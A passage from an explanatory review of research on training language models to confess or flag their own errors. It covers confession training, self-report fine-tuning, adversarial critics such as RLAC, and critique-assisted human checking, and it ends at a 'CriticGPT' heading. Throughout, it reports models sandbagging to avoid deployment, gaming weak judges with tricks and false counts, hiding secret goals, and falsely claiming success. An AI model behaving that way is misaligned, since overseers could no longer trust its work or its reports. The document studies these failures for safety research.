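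This change might reflect greater honesty, but it might also reflect more careful checking. A model that says it is unsure isn't hiding anything, and it can often resolve its doubt by rechecking its answer. Either improvement would help a person checking a biography, but the two explanations make different predictions. More careful checking could reveal mistakes the model hadn't noticed, while a greater willingness to admit fault would not.

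The trained model did worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, and it gave wrong answers to stay below that. In most of the missed cases, its confession included the wrong answers but not the reason for them. This is a serious gap for safety researchers, because they want to know the motive. It matters less for flagging factual errors, since a reader who learns which answers are wrong can correct them without knowing why the model gave them.

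### Whether honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward

If a model can fool a judge with a bad answer, it can presumably also fool the judge with a dishonest confession. Barak and colleagues respond that honesty usually takes less effort. In their example, a model given a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing code that properly passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so the trick earns more reward. When the model then writes its confession, denying the trick might again fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can show exactly how the trick worked, however hard the original task was. If the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

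Admissions are also easier for the judge to verify than denials, because it only has to check one stated fault rather than search the whole answer.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a judge that was bad at counting words. The tasks set word limits for each sentence, as in the chef's letter, and the same weak judge scored both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with false counts in brackets, and the judge caught fewer of the failed answers as training went on. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures to comply.

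The result shows that a judge weak enough to reward cheating in answers can still train a model to confess honestly. But the task suited the method well, because the model could recount its own words and the judge could confirm a wrong count once the model had confessed to it.

When a model doubts a fact, it has no line of code to point to as evidence. If it suspects that Harold Finch is the wrong co-author, it can only report that it isn't sure. Suppose a judge that can't search a library catalogue accepts 90% of the reports that call the claim sound and 60% of those that call it doubtful. The model then gets more reward for calling the claim sound, even though the claim has a 50% chance of being false. A judge that could search a catalogue would accept fewer unfounded assurances, but each check would take more work.

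The argument also depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Random mistakes do little harm. If the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, an honest report still earns 0.9 on average and a dishonest one 0.1. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they reward the model for agreeing with the judge. If the judge relies on the mistaken local history, training teaches the model to stop flagging the name Harold Finch, even when it has evidence that the co-author was his brother.

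Wang and colleagues link their work at Anthropic to the wider problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when it wouldn't do so by default. Christiano and others named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021.

Defenders of confessions can reply that a model has to know the judge's mistakes before it can exploit them. If the judge is wrong about 5% of claims, honest reports earn 0.95 on average. To earn more, a model that always tries to match the judge must predict the judge's verdicts correctly more than 95% of the time. The developer can make this harder by using several judges, or by giving the judge better tools and more time than the model has. The developer can also plant known flaws in training tasks and reward the model for reporting them, even if a judge would not have noticed them on its own.

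This reply works less well when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. The model can report honestly on most subjects and copy the judge only where it has learned to predict the judge's verdict. With factual questions, a more common problem is probably that the judge and the answering model share an error, such as the misprinted birth year. The weak-judge experiment doesn't cover this case, because that judge could be corrected with evidence it had overlooked.

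### From small factual mistakes to hidden goals

A developer can't write a training case for every kind of error, so models have to learn to admit errors on tasks they weren't trained on. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), by Li, Phuong and Tan, tests how far training on simple factual mistakes generalizes.

Their method, self-report fine-tuning, uses 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Li and colleagues turned these into 770 short conversations in which the model answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies truthfully. Half of the initial answers are false. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to produce both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make factual mistakes as well as to admit them.

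They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a goal it was told to keep secret. In one, the model acted as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address. In another, it booked flights for visitors but had to choose American Airlines even when that cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, for an F1 score of 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, nearly always admitting a hidden goal when it had one and almost never claiming one when it didn't. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as before, so the training changed only what it reported.

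This behavior is far removed from answering questions about school subjects. But the goals were written in the model's instructions, so an honest reply only required it to report text it had been given. The training also made the model less likely to follow its system prompt when system and user instructions conflicted, from 72% of the time to 61%. Some of the admissions may therefore come from ignoring the instruction to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause.

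The habit carried over only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained the model on the admissions but not on the false answers, detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details on any task. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 already admitted such simple mistakes, so it had little to learn. Training on the false answers alone lowered its accuracy in judging them from 99% to 72%. The false answers made the model less truthful about its mistakes, which may have given the training in admissions something to correct.

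Another experiment used questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. The model appeared to believe these answers. When the training replies were factually correct, so that the model had to call its own answer false, the habit mostly failed to carry over to hidden goals. When the replies instead matched the model's belief and called the wrong answer true, much of the effect returned.

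This complicates training a model to flag its errors. A developer who wants the model to flag a misprinted birth year needs outside labels, because the model's own belief about the year is wrong. Such labels can teach it which kinds of claim tend to be false, but this experiment suggests they do little to teach a general tendency to report information it has. Training for accurate flags and training for honest admissions may therefore need different examples.

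### Supplied mistakes and the model's own

Teaching a model to make mistakes also risks making it less accurate in general. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge, though they had to prompt the model to reason step by step. They concluded that the tendency to give false answers hadn't spread far. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on easier questions from SimpleQA, which GPT-4.1 had answered correctly without the extra training. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

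They tried to avoid this damage by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 made on its own. They asked it each question in a large multiple-choice set ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then trained one model on its own wrong answers to these questions, and another on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave. The two sets of conversations were otherwise the same.

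The table compares the results. The gap under pressure measures how a model behaved when it was told to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. It is the rate at which the model admitted a wrong answer was wrong, minus the rate at which it called a right answer wrong.

| Test | Untrained GPT-4.1 | Trained on supplied mistakes | Trained on its own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to SimpleQA questions it had known | 9% | 48% | 11% |
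| Gap under pressure to conceal | about 5 points | 48 points | 5 points |
| Rejected wrong answers it never gives | not compared | 89% | 89% |
| Rejected its own wrong answers | not compared | 27% | 47% |

Training on its own mistakes largely preserved the model's factual knowledge, but the honesty carried over much less well to the pressure test and to hidden goals. Chaurasia and colleagues regard this as a negative result, since they wanted both benefits. (They also give the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0% in another place, so the size of the increase from 9% to 11% is uncertain.)

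The researchers tested whether the model learned less from its own mistakes because it believed them. If so, it should have learned more from mistakes it made only occasionally than from mistakes it made most of the time. Training on either kind gave nearly the same result on hidden goals, so the strength of the belief is an unlikely explanation, although the test was small and the real cause remains unclear.

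The last row of the table is the most relevant to training a model to flag its own factual errors. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its wrong answers to new questions when shown them, compared with 27% for the other model. It also gave far fewer wrong answers. So the method that is worse at exposing hidden goals may be the better one for this purpose. But the comparison covers only wrong answers, and a model that had learned to reject more of its answers, whether right or wrong, would also score higher. Chaurasia and colleagues used one model and mostly one training run for each version.

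The original recipe could still be useful for training a reviewer. Li and colleagues had an unmodified GPT-4.1 do the tasks and the fine-tuned copy answer questions about that work. The copy detected slightly fewer hidden goals and recovered considerably fewer details, but it did far better than the original model at both. A developer could divide factual work the same way, so that a model trained on false answers never writes the text that users read.

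### Whether admissions need a separate channel

*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites confessions, self-report fine-tuning and Anthropic's experiments as support for training "honest" behaviours separately. The Anthropic results support training for honesty more clearly than they support doing it separately.

Wang and colleagues compared methods on five tests in which a Claude model makes statements that it knows enough to recognise as false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chooses the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user hints at a harmful purpose. In another, a fine-tuned version follows a coded instruction and denies that the instruction exists. The researchers did not allow training on examples from the tests, because a developer often won't know what a model is hiding.

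Before any treatment, the models were honest in 27% of cases. The best training method, which used honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, raised the rate to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Results differed widely between tests, and a model trained to conceal its goals remained among the hardest to get honest answers from.

The honest-only format did no better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary replies. Wang and colleagues tried to make the format more distinct, for instance by giving it a formal style full of decorative symbols, or by training the model to lie in ordinary replies and tell the truth in honest-only ones. Neither seemed to help. The researchers still consider the idea promising. They trained on example replies, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit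 from giving confessions a separate channel. But the good results from confessions could also come from the honesty training itself, or just from asking the question.

Asking a model about its own statements often gives a useful answer. When Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of their own statements and asked whether they contained falsehoods, the models distinguished lies from honest statements with an average AUC of 0.82. The best combination of training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Even models trained to tell a particular lie often identified it when they saw it quoted in a separate session. This suggests asking the untrained model about each claim in a new session as a simple baseline for flagging. Developers should check that confession training improves on it. The figures apply to falsehoods that the models could recognise, and would probably be lower for honest factual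 mistakes.

### Whether the habit lasts

A model that admits its errors after one training run may not do so after the next. In Feng and colleagues' 20 retrainings on number puzzles, solving rates were similar but admission rates differed widely. OLMo-2-1B, a small model from another family, varied even more, admitting between 7% and 90% of its failures. The outcome could still change in the second half of training. Ten continuations from a state saved halfway through one run admitted between 11% and 88% of failures.

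When a model didn't admit a failure, it sometimes stopped without comment and sometimes claimed success. Across the 20 runs, the share of failures with such false claims ranged from 9% to 28%. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models showed no such spread.

The reinforcement learning in these experiments rewarded only solved puzzles, so they don't test confession training. They show what can happen to an admission habit when later training doesn't reward it. That matters to a developer who trains a model to confess and then trains it on something else.

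Rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI's method does, is the obvious protection. In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, such a reward could increase admissions or bring them back, but only while the model still produced some for it to reinforce. A developer would therefore have to add the reward before admissions disappeared, or restore them with new examples.

Requesting a report also removes one source of variation. In the puzzle experiments, the models nearly always reached a point where they could have begun an admission, but differed widely in whether they made one. Inserting the paragraph break that usually preceded an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the answer was wrong didn't improve consistency further, but supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect. OpenAI's system message acts at the same point by requiring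 a report every time. It can't guarantee what the report contains, and a rate of 4.4% in one trained version of GPT-5 Thinking doesn't show how much the next version would differ, so a developer would still have to measure confessions across several training runs.

Feng and colleagues propose a method they call reference anchoring for cases where admissions earn no reward. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, but only on failed attempts in the correct format. The penalty is β, set to 0.04, times a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have drifted. Since the starting version already admits many failures, staying close to it tends to keep the model admitting them. Solved puzzles carry no penalty, so the model can still learn freely from its successes.

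Over 20 pairs of runs, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of this reduction came from the anchored models learning more slowly. At an earlier stage, when the unanchored models solved as many puzzles on average as the anchored ones, their standard deviation was 0.139. On route-finding problems, anchoring reduced the spread to about 30% of what it was without anchoring.

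The penalty made the small models more stable, but the share of route-finding problems they solved fell by about 8 percentage points. Applying the penalty only to the final lines, where the admission appears, had no detectable effect. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before the admission roughly halved the spread and lowered performance on the number puzzles by about 6 points, much as the full penalty did. Stability and performance may conflict because the model needs to change that same reasoning to solve more puzzles.

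A larger model with 7 billion weights did better on both measures. Over 19 pairs of runs, the spread fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and the model solved 6.9 percentage points more of the test puzzles. It also falsely claimed success in 14% of its failures instead of 27%, and stopped without comment in 2% instead of 21%. Feng and colleagues tested this size on only one task, so they don't conclude that anchoring has no downside in larger models. Anchoring also preserves only what the starting model already does, so if that model never admits a wrong birth year, anchoring won't make the trained model admit one.

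## Training an answering model against an error-finding model

Reference anchoring can preserve a model's habit of admitting errors but can't create one. A developer can instead train a second model to find errors and make it compete with the answering model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic) and tested it on biographies and computer programs.

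The critic selects one claim in an answer as likely to be false, and a validator checks it. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the answering model scores 0; if it is true, the scores are reversed. The method requires little checking because the validator checks only one claim per answer.

### From ten checks to one

The derivation starts from the demand that every claim be true. Let R(a, c) be 1 if claim c in answer a is true and 0 if it is false. For a ten-claim answer, the developer wants the answering model π that maximises

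E[ R(a, c₁) × R(a, c₂) × … × R(a, c₁₀) ]

where E is the average over questions and answers. A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, and the same holds for the smallest factor. The goal is therefore the same as maximising

E[ min over c of R(a, c) ]

Finding the minimum still takes up to ten checks, unless something can point to a false claim. That is the critic's job. Writing κ(a) for the claim it names in answer a, the problem becomes

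max over π, min over κ, of E[ R(a, κ(a)) ]

A perfect critic identifies a false claim whenever there is one, so it always reaches the minimum, and one check replaces ten. The formula has the same form as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which Irving and colleagues used to describe an answer that survives every objection. RLAC replaces the human judge with a validator.

The equivalence holds only for a perfect critic. In the mathematician's biography, all ten claims are true 30% of the time, so the answering model would score 0.30 on average against a perfect critic. If the critic always names claim A, the co-author, the answering model scores 0.50. If the critic names claims at random, it scores 0.90. Any excess over 0.30 is the share of biographies for which the answering model wins despite an error.

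### One round on the biography

In each training round, Wu and colleagues have the answering model write ten versions of a biography. The critic starts as a copy of the same model and has no search tool. They prompt it to rely on its own knowledge and write three lines: a reason, the number of the worst sentence, and the false claim in at most eight words. For the mathematician, the critic might write that she never worked with Harold Finch, then the sentence number, 4, and then the false claim, "She wrote a paper with Harold Finch."

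The validator first checks that sentence 4 makes this claim, which prevents the critic from being rewarded for attributing to the answer false claims it doesn't make. The validator then looks the claim up in Wikipedia using FActScore's checking component.

Suppose the critic names the co-author in all ten versions, and the name is wrong in five. Five versions win and five lose. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pairs a winner a⁺ with a loser a⁻ and adjusts the weights to reduce

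−log σ( β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)] )

where π₀ is the model as it was at the start of the round and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from it. The loss falls when the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, so the model moves towards the right co-author.

About two of the five winners will still contain another error, most often a wrong birth year. But that error is just as common among the losers, so on average this round doesn't change how likely it is.

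The critic learns from the same checks. It proposes four claims for each biography, and training favours the proposals that the validator confirms as false. At first, training most often favours the claim about the co-author. Once that claim is false less than 30% of the time, training favours the claim about the birth year more often, which pushes the critic to switch. Over many rounds, the game can therefore address the errors in an answer one after another, even though each check covers only one claim.

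Wu and colleagues describe the grading in two ways. Their algorithm scores each biography on a single proposal, but when discussing the settings they write that a biography must pass all the critic's checks. Fewer biographies would pass under the second version.

### The biography experiment

The experiment used 170 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, 120 for training and 50 for testing. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, checks every claim in every answer. ArmoRM is a reward model that grades the whole text without checking facts. Factual precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The counts are averages per biography.

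| Training | True claims | False claims | Factual precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC reached slightly higher precision with less than a fifth of the validator calls. It needs fewer calls because it checks only the claims its critic proposes. With 120 people, ten versions of each biography and four proposed claims per version, a round takes 4,800 calls, and 16 rounds take 76,800. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims, so checking all of them takes roughly 36,000 calls per round. For four-sentence biographies, which have fewer claims to skip, RLAC reduced calls by a factor of 4.4 instead of 5.7. These figures exclude the compute used to run and train the critic.

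RLAC's advantage in precision is less certain. Its biographies had on average 0.81 fewer false claims than FactTune-FS's, but also 0.77 fewer true ones, so part of the higher precision comes from saying less. The lead of 0.022 is also not much larger than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. FactScore was both the validator in training and the measure in the test, so models trained with either method could have learned its mistakes. The evidence that RLAC matches full checking with far fewer checks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms full checking.

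A test on medical conditions gave similar results, with precision of 0.955 for RLAC and 0.945 for full checking. The untrained model had already scored 0.909, so there was less to correct.

RLAC's precision on the biographies dipped from 0.653 to 0.641 in the early rounds, when the critic often objected to claims that were trivial or true. In one example, the untrained critic denied that the theologian Amina Wadud was a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall.

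### Trained and fixed critics

Wu and colleagues also ran the game with a critic that stayed fixed and with a validator that gave random verdicts. These runs used Qwen3-4B and eight sentences.

| Set-up | True claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

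The answering model had slightly higher precision with a fixed critic than with a trained one, but it achieved this by making fewer claims. Its biographies contained nearly four fewer true claims and one fewer false claim. Wu and colleagues regard this precision as inflated, though a reader who worries more about errors than gaps might still prefer these biographies.

The critics' success rates are stronger evidence for training the critic. The share of the fixed critic's objections that were right fell quickly to about 19%. About 17.5% of all claims in the test biographies from that run were false, so a critic naming claims at random would have done almost as well. The answering model had apparently learned to avoid the kinds of error that the fixed critic could recognise. The trained critic was still right about 40% of the time late in training, roughly twice the rate expected from random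 naming. These comparisons are approximate because the success rates come from training biographies and the error rates from test biographies.

In programming, where the critic proposes a test that the code should fail, the fixed critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. Training the critic had little effect on the programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the model solved 93.3% when the critic was also trained and 92.1% when it was fixed, a difference of two problems.

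### Whether this counts as self-flagging

The critic starts from the answering model's weights, but training changes each copy separately, so the model that writes the biographies never learns to flag doubtful claims. A developer who wanted flags would have to run the critic on each finished answer.

The prompt requires the critic to name exactly one error, so it would falsely flag a claim in every biography without errors. Even late in training, about 60% of its objections were to true claims. Before using these flags, the developer would want to let the critic report no error or attach a probability to its choice.

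The developer could use one model for both roles, with one prompt for writing and another for criticising. What the model learned about false claims as a critic might then improve its writing. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, and it would introduce new problems. The two scores always add up to 1, so the model would learn nothing if the training algorithm credited the total to both outputs. The algorithm would have to credit each output separately, as OpenAI does with confessions, which would also remove the incentive to plant errors.

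Shared weights could still let one role affect the other. The critic's third line restates the false claim as a plain sentence, and training makes successful objections more probable. A merged model that repeats "She wrote a paper with Harold Finch" thousands of times as a critic might become more likely to write the same sentence in a biography. The model could also learn, as a writer, which errors it tends to overlook as a critic. A merged game would therefore need a test of the answers with the flags removed.

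### What other games reward

RLAC rewards the critic for finding errors that the answering model made by accident. Other games, such as the debate game of 2018, reward persuasion, repair or deliberate deception, and so train different skills. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), a "sneaky" model writes flawed solutions to fool a verifier. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Critic-Discernment Game, and *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game based on hiding errors.

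| Game | Rewarded for answering | Rewarded for criticising | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | The claim the critic names is true | Naming a false claim | Validator |
| Debate | Convincing the judge | The same, since each debater does both | Human judge |
| Prover-verifier (sneaky role) | A wrong solution that the verifier accepts | Telling right solutions from wrong ones | Known answers |
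| Critic-Discernment | A right solution after hearing a critic, with extra for being right at first | Helpful critic: a wrong solution put right. Misleading critic: a right solution spoiled | Known answers |
| Hide and Seek | A wrong solution that is hard to diagnose and repair | A correct diagnosis that leads to a repair | Known answers |

Debate is the only one of these games that needs neither a validator nor known answers, because debaters are rewarded for convincing a human judge, but a false argument wins if the judge believes it. Irving and colleagues argue that a debate can be short because each side picks the most damaging point, so the judge can follow one line of argument instead of all of them. RLAC uses the same idea when it checks one claim instead of ten.

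The only experiment with models that Irving and colleagues report in that paper used images of handwritten digits. Two models competed to convince a classifier that could see just a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But a debater could only choose which pixel to reveal, not lie about its colour, and Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if the revealed material can be false. In a debate about the co-author, exact quotations from real documents could serve the same purpose as the pixels.

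The Critic-Discernment Game comes closest to training a model to judge its own work. The prover solves a mathematics problem and then receives a critique. A helpful critic points out the error if the solution is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if it is right. The prover isn't told which critic wrote the critique and has to decide whether to change its solution.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way for two rounds. They then showed it steps from its own solutions, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. On the harder of two problem sets, its accuracy rose from 55.4%, barely above chance, to 67.5%. On the easier set, it rose from 64.4% to 69.3%. The model therefore became better at finding errors in its own solutions, which RLAC's experiments didn't measure. But each question was about a particular step, so the model didn't have to search a whole text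 for errors.

Removing either critic reduced the gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prover facing only one kind of critic learns to trust every critique or to ignore them all. They also write that provers trained with only one kind of critic were worse at correcting themselves than the untrained model, but their figures show this only on the harder problems. The misleading critic also had to mislead well. Mathematical accuracy hardly changed after the first round, and most of the improvement came in the second, when the prover faced a critic trained to mislead.

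Hide and Seek uses one set of weights for both roles, as a merged version of RLAC would. Qwen3-4B writes wrong solutions to mathematics problems in the hiding role and diagnoses them in the other. A separate model then uses the diagnosis to attempt a repair. Under the reward formula, a well-formatted wrong solution earns the hiding role about 0.99 if the diagnosis and repair both fail, and 0.61 if both succeed. A right solution earns at most 0.05. Being wrong therefore adds more reward than going undetected, so the formula still favors writing errors when the diagnosis succeeds.

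The trained model's diagnoses helped models repair solutions with hidden errors. On average across three problem sets, the untrained Qwen3-4B repaired 42% of the solutions with its own diagnoses and 66% with the trained model's. GPT-4o improved from 36% to 67%. But the trained model had also written the errors, and it could see the correct answer when diagnosing them. A model that flags a doubtful co-author has no correct answer to compare with.

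Zou and colleagues also tried a version in which the model in the hiding role had to fool a ready-made reward model. About 95% of its errors then came with obvious clues, apparently because the reward model scored solutions highly when they included an admission of error. This resembles RLAC's result with a fixed critic, where the writer also adapted to the quirks of a single opponent. Hide and Seek also trains a model to write convincing falsehoods. GPT-4.1 got many known facts wrong after training on supplied mistakes, so a developer would be wise to use a model trained with Hide and Seek only for reviewing or for producing practice errors.

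### Errors the critic never names

In RLAC, an error lowers the answering model's score only if the critic identifies it. The answering model can therefore improve its score by shifting its errors to claims the critic doesn't check. The critic's prompt makes this easier because it specifies the most clearly verifiable error, and an error about a birth year fits that description better than one about a little-known co-author.

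The critic misses false beliefs that both models share, such as the misprinted birth year. To catch some of these, the developer could have the validator also check one random claim in each version. If all ten versions contain the misprint, there is a 65% chance that at least one check covers it. But once the critic has learned to flag the year, all ten versions lose, and DPO has no winner to compare them with. Unless the model sometimes writes the correct year, only a version that omits the year can win, so the game can teach the model to drop the claim but not to correct it.

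Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) also propose random checks of this kind in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A judge would review every answer that a critic flags, along with a random share of the rest. If the judge finds an error in an answer that the critic passed, both the critic and the answering model can lose points, so the critic no longer gains by staying silent. They report no experiment on this protocol.

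### Answers with nothing to attack

The answering model can also win by being vague. Suppose it replaces "She wrote a paper with Harold Finch" with "She worked with several colleagues." The new sentence is almost certainly true, so the critic loses its best target. If the critic then names the birth year, the answering model's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If the model also changes the birth year to "around the turn of the century", its score approaches 1, and an empty answer would never lose.

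Wu and colleagues limit this by requiring a fixed number of sentences. Even so, Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies shrank from about 34 claims to 27 during training. The number of true claims rose from 22.5 to 24.3, so the model didn't just leave things out. But a vague claim like "she worked with several colleagues" counts as much as a correct name, so the count doesn't measure whether the claims became less specific. Rewarding each specific true claim would discourage vagueness, but the validator would then have to check more claims, which would reduce the saving.

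### Mistakes by the validator

The run with random verdicts shows that the game needs a validator, since precision ended slightly below where it had started. It doesn't show how well the game works with a validator that is usually right, and competition can make a small error rate matter more. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If a program checks one claim at random in a ten-claim biography with no errors, the biography loses 5% of the time. But there is a 40% chance that the validator would reject at least one of the ten claims. The critic earns as much for a validator's mistake as for a real error, so if it has learned to recognise claims that the validator wrongly rejects, it will name one whenever it can.

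A validator that relies on Wikipedia may reject true claims about little-known people. For example, a true claim about the mathematician's co-author may fail the check because no article mentions it. The critic would then learn to name obscure facts as errors, and the answering model would learn to leave them out. To detect this, a developer could check a sample of the critic's successful objections against a second source. If the validator instead accepts false claims, the critic learns to stop naming them, just as a single model would learn to stop flagging them.

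### When answers improve and the critic stops earning

A critic that earns its reward by finding errors earns less as errors become rarer. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this with two players, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. Let p be the share of sound answers. The auditor earns C for catching a bad answer, loses F for challenging a sound one, and pays k for every check. In the basic model it can't tell good answers from bad before checking, so each check earns on average

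(1 − p)C − pF − k

The net benefit of checking is zero when the share of sound answers, p, equals (C − k)/(C + F). With C = 1, F = 0.5 and k = 0.1, checking stops being worthwhile once 60% of the answers are sound. To keep it worthwhile until 95% are sound, the developer would have to raise C to 11.5.

Suppose a bad answer gains the solver g points when nobody checks and loses it L points when caught. Being careful then benefits the solver only when the chance of a check is above g/L. At the balance point between the two players, the share of sound answers, p, depends only on the auditor's rewards. Doubling L halves the amount of checking needed to deter bad answers but leaves p at 60%. Training may not settle at this balance. When errors are common, checking earns the auditor more reward, so it checks more often and the solver becomes more careful. Checking then stops earning reward, the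 auditor checks less, and errors return.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A separate program chooses among eight sets of rewards and favours those that have recently given the best results on test problems. In their experiment, one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B either wrote a program or declined to, and another either wrote a test to expose a bug or wrote nothing.

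Partway through training with one plausible fixed set of rewards, the auditor was declining to challenge the solver's programs 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common. However, about 60% of that solver's outputs on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training, so there were still many errors to catch. The auditor may have stopped challenging partly because it is hard to write a test that exposes a bug. A simpler fixed reward kept the auditor active, so changing the rewards during training isn't the only way to prevent the collapse.

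With changing rewards, the share of wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under both fixed rewards. Most of this improvement came from the solver declining to answer, and the auditor caught fewer bugs. The solver chose fairly well when to decline. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On a newer set of programming problems, it again gave far fewer wrong answers than the other solvers, but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the solver trained with the simple fixed reward. The researchers trained each set-up only once, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

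RLAC's critic can't learn to stop objecting, because it must name a claim every time and a false alarm brings no penalty beyond the missed reward. But it can still run short of training data, because DPO needs at least one successful and one failed objection to the same biography. If each of the critic's four objections has an independent 40% chance of being right, about 84% of biographies provide such a pair. At 5%, only 19% do, and a biography without errors never does. This matters little while the answers stay accurate, but if later training brings errors back, the critic will have had little recent training in finding them. A developer could keep training the critic on false claims written by another model, as in Hide and Seek, and exclude those texts from the answering model's training.

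## Whether written critiques help people find errors

In RLAC, a validator decides whether the critic's objection is right. Without a validator, a person checking an answer has to decide for themselves. A good critique can help them find an error they had overlooked, but they may also abandon a correct judgement because of a wrong critique. Finding out which happens more often requires experiments with people.

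### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human-written examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Both tasks used the same weights, so the model could criticise its own summaries.

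Paid checkers received a question and a summary, and listed as many flaws as they could find. In half the cases they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. The summaries came from the model, from a person answering honestly, or from a person who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. Six checkers worked on each question, one for each combination of summary source and whether critiques were shown.

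Checkers listed about 50% more flaws when they were shown critiques. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. But checkers would also list more flaws if they accepted bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had built in and to judge what the checkers had found. Checkers found the built-in flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them (each with a margin of about 5 points). Valid findings rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with critiques, and the share of findings that were valid hardly changed, going from 73% to 71%.

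This stricter test covered only summaries written by people. For the model's own summaries, nobody had a list of the true flaws, so the increase in flaws found depends on the judgement of checkers who had just read the model's critiques. The experiment is better evidence that a model can help people check someone else's text than that it can help them check its own. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most of the model's critiques concerned things the summary had left out. Checkers also found more inaccuracies, but the increase was modest.

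### Detecting a flaw and describing it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measure the difference by having the model write two answers to a question and comparing ways to choose between them. They calculate three scores:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the model keeps the answer that it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
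- C is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious and valid each critique is, and the answer with the less damaging critique wins.

The gap between detecting and describing errors is D − C. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's biographies name the right co-author, so G is 50%. Both versions are right in a quarter of pairs, both are wrong in another quarter, and only one is right in the remaining half. If the model's own estimate picks the right version in 80% of those mixed pairs, D is 25% + 0.8 × 50% = 65%. If its critiques lead to the right choice in 60% of them, C is 55%, and the gap is 10 percentage points.

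In the experiments, D was higher than C for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but lower for addition and a reading test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. The measure is rough. A model might rate an answer as poor because its style resembles a careless writer's, without detecting a specific flaw, and C has an advantage because a person filters out the bad critiques. Still, the gap suggests that a model may sometimes flag the right claim but be unable to write a useful critique of it.

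### CriticGPT

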